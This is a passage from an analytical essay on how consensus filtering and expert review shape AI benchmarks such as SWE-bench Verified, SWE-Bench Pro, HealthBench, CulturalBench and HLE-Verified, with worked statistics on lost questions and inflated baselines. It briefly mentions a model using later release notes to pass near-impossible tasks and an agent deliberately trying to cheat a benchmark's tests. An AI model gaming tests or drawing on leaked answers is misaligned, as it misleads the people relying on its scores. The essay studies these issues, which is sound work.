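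Recent scores make the 8% estimate harder to interpret. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, an archived leaderboard, lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026, so the model missed only nine questions. If 16 questions are invalid, it must have matched the key on at least seven of them. It could have guessed what the writer meant, made the same mistake, or seen the questions in training. The estimate could also be too high. In any case, differences of one or two questions between the top models are weak evidence of differences in their knowledge of science.

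### What different agreement rules remove

Other builders use looser or stricter rules, and the losses range from about 6% to more than two thirds.

| Set | What the experts saw | Rule for keeping material | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | The question, then the key | The expert and non-expert conditions above | 64% of 546 questions |
| FrontierScience | The question, answer and solution | Writer and reviewer agree | Not reported |
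| SATA-BENCH | The question, original answer and four model answers | Two annotators agree, or a third settles it | 5.6% of 1,650 questions |
| HealthBench's consensus subset | A conversation and general criteria for a good reply | Physicians agree on at least one criterion | 27% of 5,000 conversations |
| SWE-bench Verified | The task and its tests | None of three developers reports a serious fault | 68.3% of 1,699 tasks |

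These losses do not show which sets are better, because a strict rule removes more good questions, a set with better drafts loses fewer questions, and some of the shares measure something other than faults.

#### FrontierScience

In FrontierScience, at least one independent expert reviewed each Olympiad problem and at least two reviewed each Research task. If a writer and a reviewer disagreed, they had to reach a consensus or discard the question. Discussion can save a good question that the reviewer has misunderstood, but a confident writer may also talk a reviewer out of a valid objection. Wang and colleagues do not report how many disputes ended in a corrected question and how many in a reviewer changing their mind.

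After a final review by experts in each subject, Wang and colleagues chose 100 of more than 500 Olympiad problems and 60 of more than 200 Research tasks for public release. They kept the others private so that they could later check whether models had trained on the public ones, so these figures don't show how many questions the experts rejected.

The writers had also discarded or changed questions that OpenAI's internal models answered well. As with HLE, this probably raised the share of wrong answer keys among the questions that reached the reviewers. The reviewers then had to remove these errors by checking the keys, the method more likely to miss a plausible error.

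#### SATA-BENCH

SATA-BENCH's reported losses don't match the size of its published set. Removing all 93 discarded questions from the 1,650 reviewed would leave 1,557, but the published set has 1,604, the number left after removing only the 46 with quality problems. The 47 disputed questions may have been put back, or one of the counts may be wrong.

The description of the rule is also inconsistent. According to the main text, the builders excluded questions on which three annotators lacked consensus, but according to the appendix, a third annotator stepped in only when the first two disagreed. The appendix's version is easier to satisfy, so anyone comparing loss rates needs to know which one the builders used.

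#### HealthBench

HealthBench scores a model's replies to health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote, more than 48,000 in total. A reply gains points for good advice and loses them for harmful or invented information. The consensus subset uses only 34 general criteria with strong physician agreement, such as whether advice to seek emergency care appears early and clearly. OpenAI labels this version "Validated by 2+ Physicians". Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* that the subset contains the 3,671 conversations with at least one positive consensus criterion.

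The subset therefore keeps 73% of the conversations but a smaller share of what the full test measured. Most of the original criteria were specific to one conversation, such as whether a reply to a patient starting insulin addresses a fear of needles. A model can do well on the remaining general criteria and still get such details wrong.

Physicians who accept a criterion may also disagree about whether a reply meets it. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged the same reply against one of the 34 criteria, and found disagreement in 22.5% of them. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore only about 0.36.

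Choosing different physicians would probably not help much. Consistent differences between individual physicians accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more on cases within their own specialty, but this test was weak because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged.

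Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Where the only uncertainty was an open medical question, they disagreed in 13.4%. A builder could therefore try adding missing details, such as the patient's age or symptoms, before paying for another physician. But these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would probably remain.

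Agreement among physicians also differs from agreement with the medical evidence. *Position* (2026) compared the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related set, with clinical guidelines. Of 985 clinical criteria, 881 had support in the guideline, 67 had none, and 28 contradicted it. For the other nine, the guideline acknowledged a lack of evidence or consensus. A language model did the matching, and the paper allows for an error rate of up to 3% after manual checks, or about 30 criteria, so the count of 28 contradictions is only approximate. A criterion without guideline support may still be good medical practice, but a contradiction gives reviewers something specific to look up.

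#### FrontierMath

Experts can miss many errors even in problems whose answers are definitely right or wrong. FrontierMath consists of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours, and expert mathematicians vetted them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones across all difficulty levels, a total of 147 out of what must have been 350. Some corrections may not have changed an answer, but with a rate this high, users could infer little from the expert vetting about how many problems were free of errors.

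### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given a user's description of the problem and the project's code, which it must edit. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works and whether everything else still does. These tests serve as the answer key, but they are open to kinds of error that don't arise with a multiple-choice answer.

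One task, for instance, described a setting that a program ignored. The hidden tests required the fixed program to issue a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had chosen in a later discussion. The model could not see that discussion, so it could fix the problem sensibly and still fail the tests.

In 2024, OpenAI asked 93 developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, and three developers reviewed each task. They rated how underspecified the description was and whether the tests would reject valid solutions, each on a scale from 0 to 3. Ratings of 2 or 3 meant a serious fault. The worst of the three ratings counted, so one developer could exclude a task. Developers could also flag other major problems.

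This rule excluded 68.3% of the tasks. Developers flagged the description in 38.3% of tasks and the tests in 61.1%, with some overlap. OpenAI acknowledges that the process probably removed too many. If each developer wrongly reports a serious fault in 10% of sound tasks, and their errors are independent, three developers together will exclude 27% of those tasks. At an error rate of 20%, they will exclude almost half.

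The filter also removed long tasks more often than short ones. Developers estimated that 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. OpenAI included as many of these as it could in the final set of 500, but that was only 45. Roughly 12% of the longer tasks passed the review, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. Longer tasks may have had more faults, since their descriptions leave out more detail, but the final set still measures mainly short repairs.

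GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The shift towards shorter tasks may explain part of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, as one would expect if the review had removed many impossible tasks.

#### What the reviewers missed

OpenAI re-examined 138 of the set's 500 tasks in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). These tasks were chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every reported fault. The reviewers found serious problems in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

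That percentage does not apply to the whole set, because faulty tasks are more common among those that a strong model fails. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, 16% of SWE-bench Verified would be flawed.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention. In one task, the model had to make a program show type information in its diagrams. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. For example, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three problems at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the model covered only one.

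Any of the three developers could exclude a task, yet 82 of the tasks they passed were later found to be faulty. About 1,160 tasks failed the original review. Even if all of those were faulty, at least 6.6% of the faulty tasks passed. If the developers missed faults independently, each must have missed about 40% of them. If only half of the excluded tasks were faulty, each developer's miss rate rises to about 50%.

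More likely, some faults were obvious to everyone and others were hard for any reader to see. To spot the `get_annotation` problem, a developer has to imagine a correct solution that uses a different name. Someone who knows the original solution may find its choice of name so natural that no alternative comes to mind. Key review has the same weakness, and adding a third or sixth reader may not fix it. The later auditors had the advantage of knowing which tasks a strong model kept failing. They may also have known the projects better, since OpenAI had not required its original reviewers to be familiar with them.

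The flaws mattered more as models improved. If 82 tasks were practically impossible, a perfect model would score about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. A model could still exceed that limit, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included information from the project's later release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

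### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation about five months later, in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. The leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter first examined each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the project's code and the ability to run tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the set). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and together identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

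The engineers had to form their own view from the description, the tests and the original solution before they could use the automated analysis. This reduced anchoring, although the original solution could still have influenced them. If they also knew that the filter had flagged every task they were reviewing, they may have been too ready to find fault. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have tested this. It would also have shown how many faults the filter missed among the other 445 tasks, which neither review covered. If 5% of those were broken, that would add about 22 broken tasks.

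An independent audit gives some support to the estimate. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reviewed the whole set and found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. OpenAI's higher figure also includes tasks whose tests are lenient enough to pass incomplete solutions. The engineers chose this fault more often than any other for 9.4% of the set, and the agents did so for 4.1%. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two figures fall to about 25% and 23%, close to the top of the independent range.

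Lenient tests may also help explain how a model could pass 80.3% of a set in which 30% of the tasks are broken, since some broken tasks accept incomplete solutions. A model might also guess what an overly strict test requires, or reproduce the published solution from its training data.

Spending more time on each task reduces such faults but does not eliminate them. Tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, which tests AI agents on command-line work, received an average of three hours of human review each, and the benchmark's builders also had an AI agent try to cheat. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, a later audit, jonathanpgabor asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how thoroughly each task's tests covered its instructions. Fifteen tasks scored 3 or lower out of 5, and the auditor judged that tasks with such scores had genuine problems. Confirming that a correct solution passes the tests does not show that an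 incomplete one would fail.

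## Which questions does consensus filtering remove, and what does that do to scores?

OpenAI's review of SWE-bench removed long tasks more often than short ones. Readers can see this because the reviewers estimated how long every task would take, including the ones they rejected. Chiu and colleagues give no similar breakdown of the more than 1,300 questions that CulturalBench's vote removed. Losing a random sample of questions would only widen the margin of error, but if some kinds of question failed more often than others, the vote also changed what the set measures.

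### Four reasons a question can fail

| Why voters don't agree | Example | Effect of dropping the question |
|---|---|---|
| The question is faulty | Two options describe the same object | Removes an error |
| The answer is hard | The legal alternatives to military service in South Korea | Makes the set easier |
| Only some people know the custom | A festival dish eaten in one province | Narrows the set to nationally known customs |
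| Informed people differ | What counts as vegetarian in India | Hides variation within the culture |

All four can produce the same three-to-two vote. Voters may split between two options that mean the same thing, or two of them may misremember the law. Someone from another province may name their own festival dish without realising that the question is about a different dish. CulturalBench's "no knowledge" answer helps to identify the third kind, but only when voters recognise that they don't know the answer.

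Even a split between careful annotators doesn't prove that a question has two good answers. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a task built on sentences that leave an activity unstated, such as "she began the book". Annotators disagreed about what followed from them, although typically only one label was correct. The paper attributes the disagreement to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario. For example, someone who immediately thinks of reading may not consider that she could be writing the book.

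The vote is especially likely to remove questions about local customs. Suppose everyone in a region with 30% of a country's population knows a custom, and nobody elsewhere does. If the five voters are a random sample of the country, a question about that custom passes the four-vote rule only about 3% of the time. A question about a custom that 80% of the country knows passes about 74% of the time. Nobody disputes either custom, but the surviving questions would be almost entirely about the more widespread kind.

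### Does disagreement disappear with more votes?

If most disagreements between annotators came from careless mistakes, a builder could recover the removed questions by collecting more votes. The most detailed evidence on this comes from natural language inference, where researchers have had many more annotators label existing items.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 sentence pairs from each of five collections and showed each pair to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed 14 people whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's and 37 who had given too few usable ratings. That left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

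They reasoned that if disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair would form a single bell curve around the true answer. For each pair, they set ten ratings aside, fitted two models to the rest, one with a single peak and one that could have several, and checked which better predicted the ten. For most pairs, the two models did equally well. Where they differed, the one with several peaks usually predicted better, so the ten ratings tended to split in the same way as the rest.

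This rules out random carelessness as the full explanation for those pairs. A badly worded sentence is still a possible cause, since a phrase with two meanings would also split every new group of raters the same way.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 labels per item. Their set, *ChaosNLI*, includes 3,113 items from two older collections, SNLI and MNLI, on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. CulturalBench's rule would have dropped all of them. The new annotators had to pass a test on easy items, and about one in ten of the items they then saw was a hidden check. Nie and colleagues blocked anyone who scored below 75% on these checks.

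Two of the items show how little a vote of three to two reveals:

| First statement | Second statement | Original votes | New votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman sits on a bench wearing headphones | She is listening to music | 3 "follows", 2 "unsettled" | 7 "follows", 93 "unsettled" |
| A person glides with a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety | 3 "follows", 2 "unsettled" | 50 "follows", 50 "unsettled" |

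The headphones item has a clear answer, and the original majority got it wrong. People still split evenly on the parachute item after 100 votes. A five-person filter would drop both items, although only the parachute item is contested.

The most popular label changed on 25% of the relabelled SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. More votes can therefore keep some questions in the set and correct their answer keys, but the larger group still disagreed on many of the others. In a pilot with 50 new labels per item, Nie and colleagues found more agreement on SNLI items that had originally been unanimous than on those that had split three to two. The entropy of the labels, which is zero when everyone agrees, averaged 0.31 on the unanimous items and 0.80 on the split ones.

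People disagree persistently about social behaviour as well as language inference. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a collection of social media posts that three annotators each labelled as hateful, offensive or neither, highlighting the words behind their choice. Most pairs of annotators who chose different labels had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. They had evidently noticed the same language but drawn the line between "offensive" and "hateful" in different places. The study had three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, so it could not establish whether those differences were cultural or personal.

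### Does disagreement follow group lines?

Dropping divided questions reduces variety but favours no particular group if disagreement is mostly personal. When disagreement follows age, ethnicity or region, the vote tends to keep questions on which the groups agree and questions on which the largest group of voters is big enough to meet the threshold by itself.

How much ratings vary with annotators' demographics depends on the subject. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, with other collections. Each DICES conversation has 123 ratings from annotators in 48 demographic combinations. Agreement beyond chance on DICES is only 0.24, yet the annotators' recorded demographics do little to predict their ratings. In a larger collection of toxicity ratings,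 agreement is almost the same, at 0.27, but demographics, especially age, predict the ratings well. Politeness ratings show higher agreement, at 0.44, and strong differences by race.

An agreement score therefore doesn't show whether groups differ, and a builder who saw only 0.24 and 0.27 might assume that the two collections had the same problem. Even the weak result for DICES applies only to the characteristics its builders recorded, and people may also differ by religion, politics or experience with chatbots.

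Often nobody can check which questions consensus filtering removes. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, did not report annotator demographics. Simple majority settled disagreements in 48 datasets, and only nine discarded the disputed items.

These two practices affect minorities differently. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a survey of research on subjective labelling, argues that majority voting typically overwrites the judgements of marginalised groups with a Western, White and male perspective. That criticism applies to a dataset that keeps a divided item and records the majority's answer as correct. CulturalBench's filter usually drops such an item, so a model isn't marked wrong for giving the minority's answer, but the minority's custom is missing from the test. CulturalBench also recruits separate voters for every country, which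 prevents Americans from outvoting Peruvians, though Peruvians from Lima could still outvote those from the highlands.

#### One pool's consensus against another's

Whether a vote is unanimous depends on who votes. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison and could prefer either answer or call it a tie. The two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time.

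Jha then looked only at the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these, and on 9.2% they preferred opposite answers. A second collection gave similar results. On 246 comparisons where its builders were unanimous and so were the experts they had recruited, the two groups gave different verdicts on 30.5% and preferred opposite answers on 8.5%.

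Two votes are a weaker test than four of five, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Preferences between answers also depend more on taste than customs do. But a builder who hired only crowdworkers would have seen unanimous votes on all 2,885 comparisons, with no reason to suspect that experts would reverse about one in eleven.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism labels in several Arabic dialects, cites research in which annotators' beliefs and identities shaped what they found offensive. A national panel drawn from one city or social class could likewise approve questions about its own customs by five votes to none and drop questions about everyone else's.

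### How thin is coverage by country?

CulturalBench has an average of about 38 questions for each of its 45 countries and regions, but the counts range from 17 to 59. By the formula for standard error used earlier, a model with 60% accuracy has the following uncertainty:

| Questions for the country | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 12 points | ±23 points |
| 38 | 8 points | ±16 points |
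| 59 | 6 points | ±13 points |

With 17 questions, one answer changes the score by nearly six points. For a model that scores around 60%, the gap between two countries with 17 questions each has to be about 33 points to be statistically significant. The normal approximation is rough for so few questions, but the margins would still be wide with a more exact method.

Comparisons across all 45 regions are even easier to misread. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% in every region, and each region has 38 questions. By chance alone, its scores would typically range from about 42% in its worst region to about 78% in its best. A chart of those results would wrongly suggest a strong bias against some cultures.

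The vote explains only part of these margins. If the country with 17 questions lost the same share as the whole set, it began with about 30 candidates, and keeping all of them would still have left a standard error of about nine points. Reducing that to five points would take 96 surviving questions. At the same retention rate, one country would need about 170 candidates and 860 votes, which would be a lot for a pool as small as Bangladesh's.

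A country might also have 17 questions because its annotators wrote few, or because they wrote 60 and filtering removed most of them. Readers can't tell which from the final counts, or whether questions about religion failed more often than questions about food. That seems plausible, because religious practice often varies within a country.

Publishing the discarded questions with their vote tallies would answer much of this. Researchers could compare losses by region and topic and see how often voters answered "no knowledge". They could also show a sample of the questions to new voters from other parts of the country. If the new voters agreed on an answer, the original split probably depended on who happened to vote. If they split in the same way, someone would still have to read the question to decide whether its wording or a real difference in custom caused the split.

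### Do models look better after the filter?

Removing disputed questions should usually raise a model's score, because the model is less likely to match an answer that people disagree on. Nie and colleagues tested this by sorting ChaosNLI items by how much the 100 annotators agreed. The language models of the time matched the majority answer on about 90% of the items with the most agreement, but on only about 50% of those with the least, where some models did no better than chance.

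Those models are now very old, but recent models may still score low on disputed items. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 recent models agreed with human answers on an average of 90.6% of items from αNLI, 81.2% from SNLI and 66.0% from MNLI, the three collections that Nie and colleagues relabelled. In 2020, the best model matched the majority of the 100 annotators on 63.5% of the relabelled MNLI items. If the items and answer keys are the same, models have improved very little on MNLI in six years.

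The same study found 38 MNLI items on which all 32 models disagreed with the human answer. Some may reveal shared weaknesses in the models. On others, the human answer may have won a narrow vote that a different group of people would have decided differently. A consensus filter would remove many of the items with narrow votes, so the remaining failures would be better evidence of model weaknesses.

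*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* found that the three models it tested sided with the majority on about 70% of the HateXplain posts where annotators disagreed. If models treat divided cultural questions the same way, scoring those questions against the majority answer would reward models for reproducing the majority view, while dropping them would leave that tendency unmeasured.

### The human baseline rises too

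Chiu and colleagues' human baseline for CulturalBench is 92.4%. But the questions are in the set because people agreed on the answers, so a high human score is partly a result of the filter.

The size of the effect depends on whose answers make up the baseline. If the baseline uses the same five votes that selected the questions, and a vote counts as correct when it includes the keyed answer, the average cannot fall below 80%. Suppose five people guess at random among four options, and the builder keeps only the questions on which at least four of them give the same answer. Their own guesses would score 81% on those questions, while five new people guessing at random would average 25%.

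Under that method, 92.4% would mean that 62% of the answers in the key had five votes and the rest had four. New voters who know the customs well could also plausibly score 92.4%. Using new voters would avoid the circularity, but removing questions that people like them find hard or disputed would still raise their scores.

The invented pool of 700 clear and 300 contested questions shows how the choice could change a comparison with a model. People pick the leading answer 90% of the time on clear questions and 60% on contested ones. Suppose a model scores 90% on the clear questions and 50% on the contested ones, close to the highest and lowest accuracies in ChaosNLI. The second and third rows use the questions that pass the four-vote rule.

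| Questions and people | People | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 candidates | 81% | 78% | 3 points |
| Surviving questions, new people | 86% | 85% | 1 point |
| Surviving questions, original voters | 92% | 85% | 7 points |

The model's knowledge and the people's knowledge are the same in every row. Filtering narrows the gap between their scores when new people take the test, because it removes questions on which the model was weaker. The gap more than doubles if the original voters' answers are scored instead, because the builder has selected the questions on which those particular people happened to agree.

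An inflated baseline of this size wouldn't overturn the 2024 comparison with GPT-4o, which trailed people by 31 points on the Hard form. The inflation matters more when a model scores 88% or 90% and a developer wants to know whether it has reached human level. A fair baseline would come from new people who answer the final questions in the same form as the model, with the same scoring rule.

Weak answer keys can also distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Nie and colleagues asked another 100 people to label a random 200 of the relabelled MNLI items and took their majority answer on each. These answers matched the original five-vote key 66% of the time, and the best models matched it 67% of the time on the full set, so models appeared to have caught up with people. Against the 100-vote key, the new group scored 86% and the best model 64%. Removing questions whose keys rest on narrow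 majorities can therefore reveal a human lead that bad keys had hidden.

### When do rankings change?

A filter that raised every model's score by five points would not change the ranking. The ranking can change if the filter removes questions on subjects where the models have different strengths. Suppose a set begins with 100 questions about food and 100 about family life, and the vote keeps 80 of the food questions and 40 of the family ones.

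| | Food accuracy | Family accuracy | Score before the vote | Score after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 65% | 70% |
| Model B | 70% | 62% | 66% | 67% |

Model B leads before the vote and trails afterwards because the vote made food questions two-thirds of the test, and Model A is better at them. A builder could correct for this by reporting the two subjects separately or weighting them equally, provided that the remaining family questions still resemble the removed ones.

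Some evidence suggests that real rankings depend on the mix of questions in this way. In *Global MMLU*, a multilingual version of a widely used set of exam questions, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) found that models ranked differently on questions that require cultural knowledge than on questions that don't. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Grok 4.6 had the lowest agreement of the 32 models on MNLI and the highest on αNLI. The two datasets involve different tasks, so the reversal may have nothing to do with levels of human agreement.

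Jha kept the questions the same but replaced the experts' verdicts with the crowd's. The six models' win rates changed by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and their ranking stayed the same. But two models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimated a 38% chance that they would swap places. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed place 28% of the time.

The risk grows with the number of models, because their scores are closer together when more of them share the same range. Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one of ten models with evenly spaced scores would change place, and a chance of over 99.9% with twenty. Many of these changes would be swaps between neighbours, which matter little to someone choosing between a strong model and a weak one but matter more when a developer announces that its model is first by half a point.

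None of these studies scored the same models before and after a consensus filter. CulturalBench's builders could do this using their discarded questions, but they would have to decide which answers to count as correct when voters never agreed. Using the most popular answer would bring back the weak answer keys that the filter removed.

### Dropping divided questions as part of the definition

If historians disagree about an answer, a school examiner will usually remove the question, and few people would call the exam biased. Nie and colleagues, who argue for measuring the full range of opinion in language tasks, accept that a single correct answer can suit tests of well-defined knowledge or norms. *Web(er) of Hate* similarly argues that a single label is appropriate when the guidelines intend one interpretation, but counterproductive when the aim is to record how people's judgements vary.

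On this view, CulturalBench tests customs that people in a country widely recognise, so questions that divide them are outside its scope. Many of its questions ask what people "usually" or "commonly" do, which supports this reading. If five Singaporeans can't agree on what people usually use to reserve a seat, there may be no usual object, and marking a model wrong for choosing a book would be unfair. A model that doesn't know a country's widely shared customs also has a gap in its knowledge, whatever else the test leaves out.

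This is a good reason to drop contested questions, but it doesn't justify the other losses. A question that failed because two voters misread it may describe a custom that nearly everyone shares. A regional festival dish isn't contested either, and it belongs in the test if the builder wants to include customs found anywhere in the country, rather than only those known across it. A builder who wants only customs known across the country should describe the score as knowledge of widely shared customs. Knowledge of Indian or Indonesian culture is a much broader claim, especially where customs differ greatly between communities.

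Five votes are also too few to apply the definition precisely. If four of five randomly chosen people recognise a custom, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the population that recognises it runs from about 28% to 99%. Even if all five recognise it, the interval includes shares just under half. The filter raises the proportion of widely shared customs in a set, but it can't establish that any particular custom is widely shared.

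## What can be done with disputed questions besides dropping them?

When a question fails a vote, the builder can put it to people who are more likely to know the answer or ask experts to repair it. The builder can also publish it with a warning label, or keep the divided votes and score models against them.

### Asking people who are more likely to know

Chiu and colleagues took the failed CulturalBench questions that most voters had answered with "no knowledge" and had narrower groups vote on them again. For example, people living in Wales answered questions about Welsh customs, which voters in England might never have come across. They could also select voters by ethnicity, choosing African Americans, for example.

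The first vote had almost no chance of keeping a question about a custom known only in Wales, which has about 5% of the United Kingdom's population. At least four of five randomly chosen British voters would know such a custom only about three times in 100,000. If all five voters were Welsh and 90% of people in Wales knew the custom, at least four would know it about 92% of the time.

Chiu and colleagues do not report how many questions the second vote saved. They could run it only for the United States and the United Kingdom, because their recruitment platform offered no finer divisions for most other places. Questions about a single Indian state or Indonesian island therefore got no second vote. Finer divisions on the platform would not have solved the problem everywhere. Bangladesh, for example, has eight administrative divisions, so a pool of fewer than 30 annotators averages fewer than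 four per division, and the vote needs five.

The "no knowledge" answers are a sensible way to choose which questions deserve another vote, but they don't identify questions that voters get wrong without realising it, such as the one about a provincial festival dish. A builder could catch more of these by asking every question writer where the custom is practised.

The question should also name that place. If the answer key is based on Welsh votes but the question asks about "British culture", a model could lose credit for describing what most British people do.

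A second vote also makes bad questions more likely to pass. Random guesses meet the four-vote rule about 6% of the time, so two rounds would let through about 12%. One extra vote by a better-qualified group is reasonable, but repeating the vote until a question passes would defeat the purpose of the threshold.

### Repairing the question or its key

Better-placed voters can't help if the wording is faulty or none of the options is right. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, attempted a large repair of Humanity's Last Exam, the expert-written set in which FutureHouse had found many doubtful answers. They sorted its 2,500 questions into three groups:

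| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as published | 668 | 27% |
| Repaired | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

In the first stage, the team looked for questions that needed no changes. Outside specialists judged the wording, the answer and the rationale separately. Several AI models then made eight attempts at each question, and the team compared their answers with the key. In-house experts reviewed this evidence and accepted a question only if its wording and answer seemed right.

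Reviewers passed 27% of the questions. They needed positive evidence that a question was sound, so the 73% that failed may include correct questions that nobody could confirm.

In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed repairs. They fixed the wording first, then the solution, then the answer, and explained each change. AI models could suggest repairs too, but in-house experts chose or assembled the final version. Edits had to be as small as possible and preserve what the question was meant to test. If a question needed more than that, the teams marked it as beyond repair.

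Some repairs look straightforward. One medical question described complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and the answer key gave the site of the damage as the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The reviewers changed the answer to the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

It can be hard to repair a question without changing its purpose. Another repaired question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked what share of the draft should be accepted if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 100%, because calculations on real hardware differ slightly between the two steps. The reviewers changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. But if the writer wanted to test knowledge of real hardware, the intended answer would now be marked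 wrong. Adding "in theory" or "in practice" to the question would have made clear which answer was correct.

#### What the repairs did to scores

Zhai and colleagues tested models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or key changed.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
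|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the overall gains as 7 to 10 points, although DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5. The repairs raised every model's score but did not change the ranking, except to separate two models that had tied at 30%.

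GPT-5.2 gained 10 points overall and 38 points on the changed questions, so the changed questions must make up about 26% of the test. The team repaired 46%, so many repairs probably corrected only the rationale, which does not affect a model's score.

The repaired questions were easier for the models than the unchanged ones. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on the repaired questions, and the same arithmetic implies that it scored about 40% on the unchanged ones. For Grok 4.1, the figures are 43% and about 24%. HLE's original screening could explain this, since it let easy questions through if their answer keys were wrong. The unchanged questions also include many of the uncertain ones, which may still have wrong answer keys.

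More worryingly, the repairs may have moved some keys towards the answers models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues treated the models' answers as clues and did not accept agreement between models as proof. But repeated failure by strong models could prompt experts to recheck a question, while a wrong key that matched the models' answers would attract less suspicion. The check is therefore better at finding errors that lower scores than errors that raise them.

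The team also has an interest in the results, because its members work at Alibaba, some on the company's Qwen models. The results show no obvious sign of favouritism, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, less than GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2. For a stronger test, outside experts could solve a sample of the repaired questions without seeing the new keys or any model's answers.

#### The cost by subject

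Zhai and colleagues confined repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought reviewers could settle answers reliably. The fate of a flagged question therefore depended heavily on its subject. Among the questions that failed the first stage, reviewers judged the original answers as follows:

| Subject | Right | Wrong | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60% | 37% | About 4% |
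| Biology and medicine | 59% | 38% | About 3% |
| Physics, engineering, humanities and social science | Under 30% in each | Few | Roughly two-thirds to three-quarters |

Reviewers could nearly always reach a verdict in mathematics and biology, but most flagged questions in engineering and the humanities stayed uncertain, usually with doubts about both the wording and the answer. The share of uncertain questions was almost as high in physics, even though it was one of the five fields open to repair.

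An "uncertain" label may reflect the reviewers' expertise more than any problem with the question. The team recruited experts in the five technical fields, so a question about medieval law could remain uncertain because no suitable historian looked at it.

Zhai and colleagues defend their caution by arguing that a flawed question biases the results, while leaving out a good one mainly reduces coverage. But the uncertain questions are unevenly spread across subjects, so leaving them out would give mathematics and biology more weight in the exam and favour models that are strong in those subjects.

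#### The revision of FrontierMath

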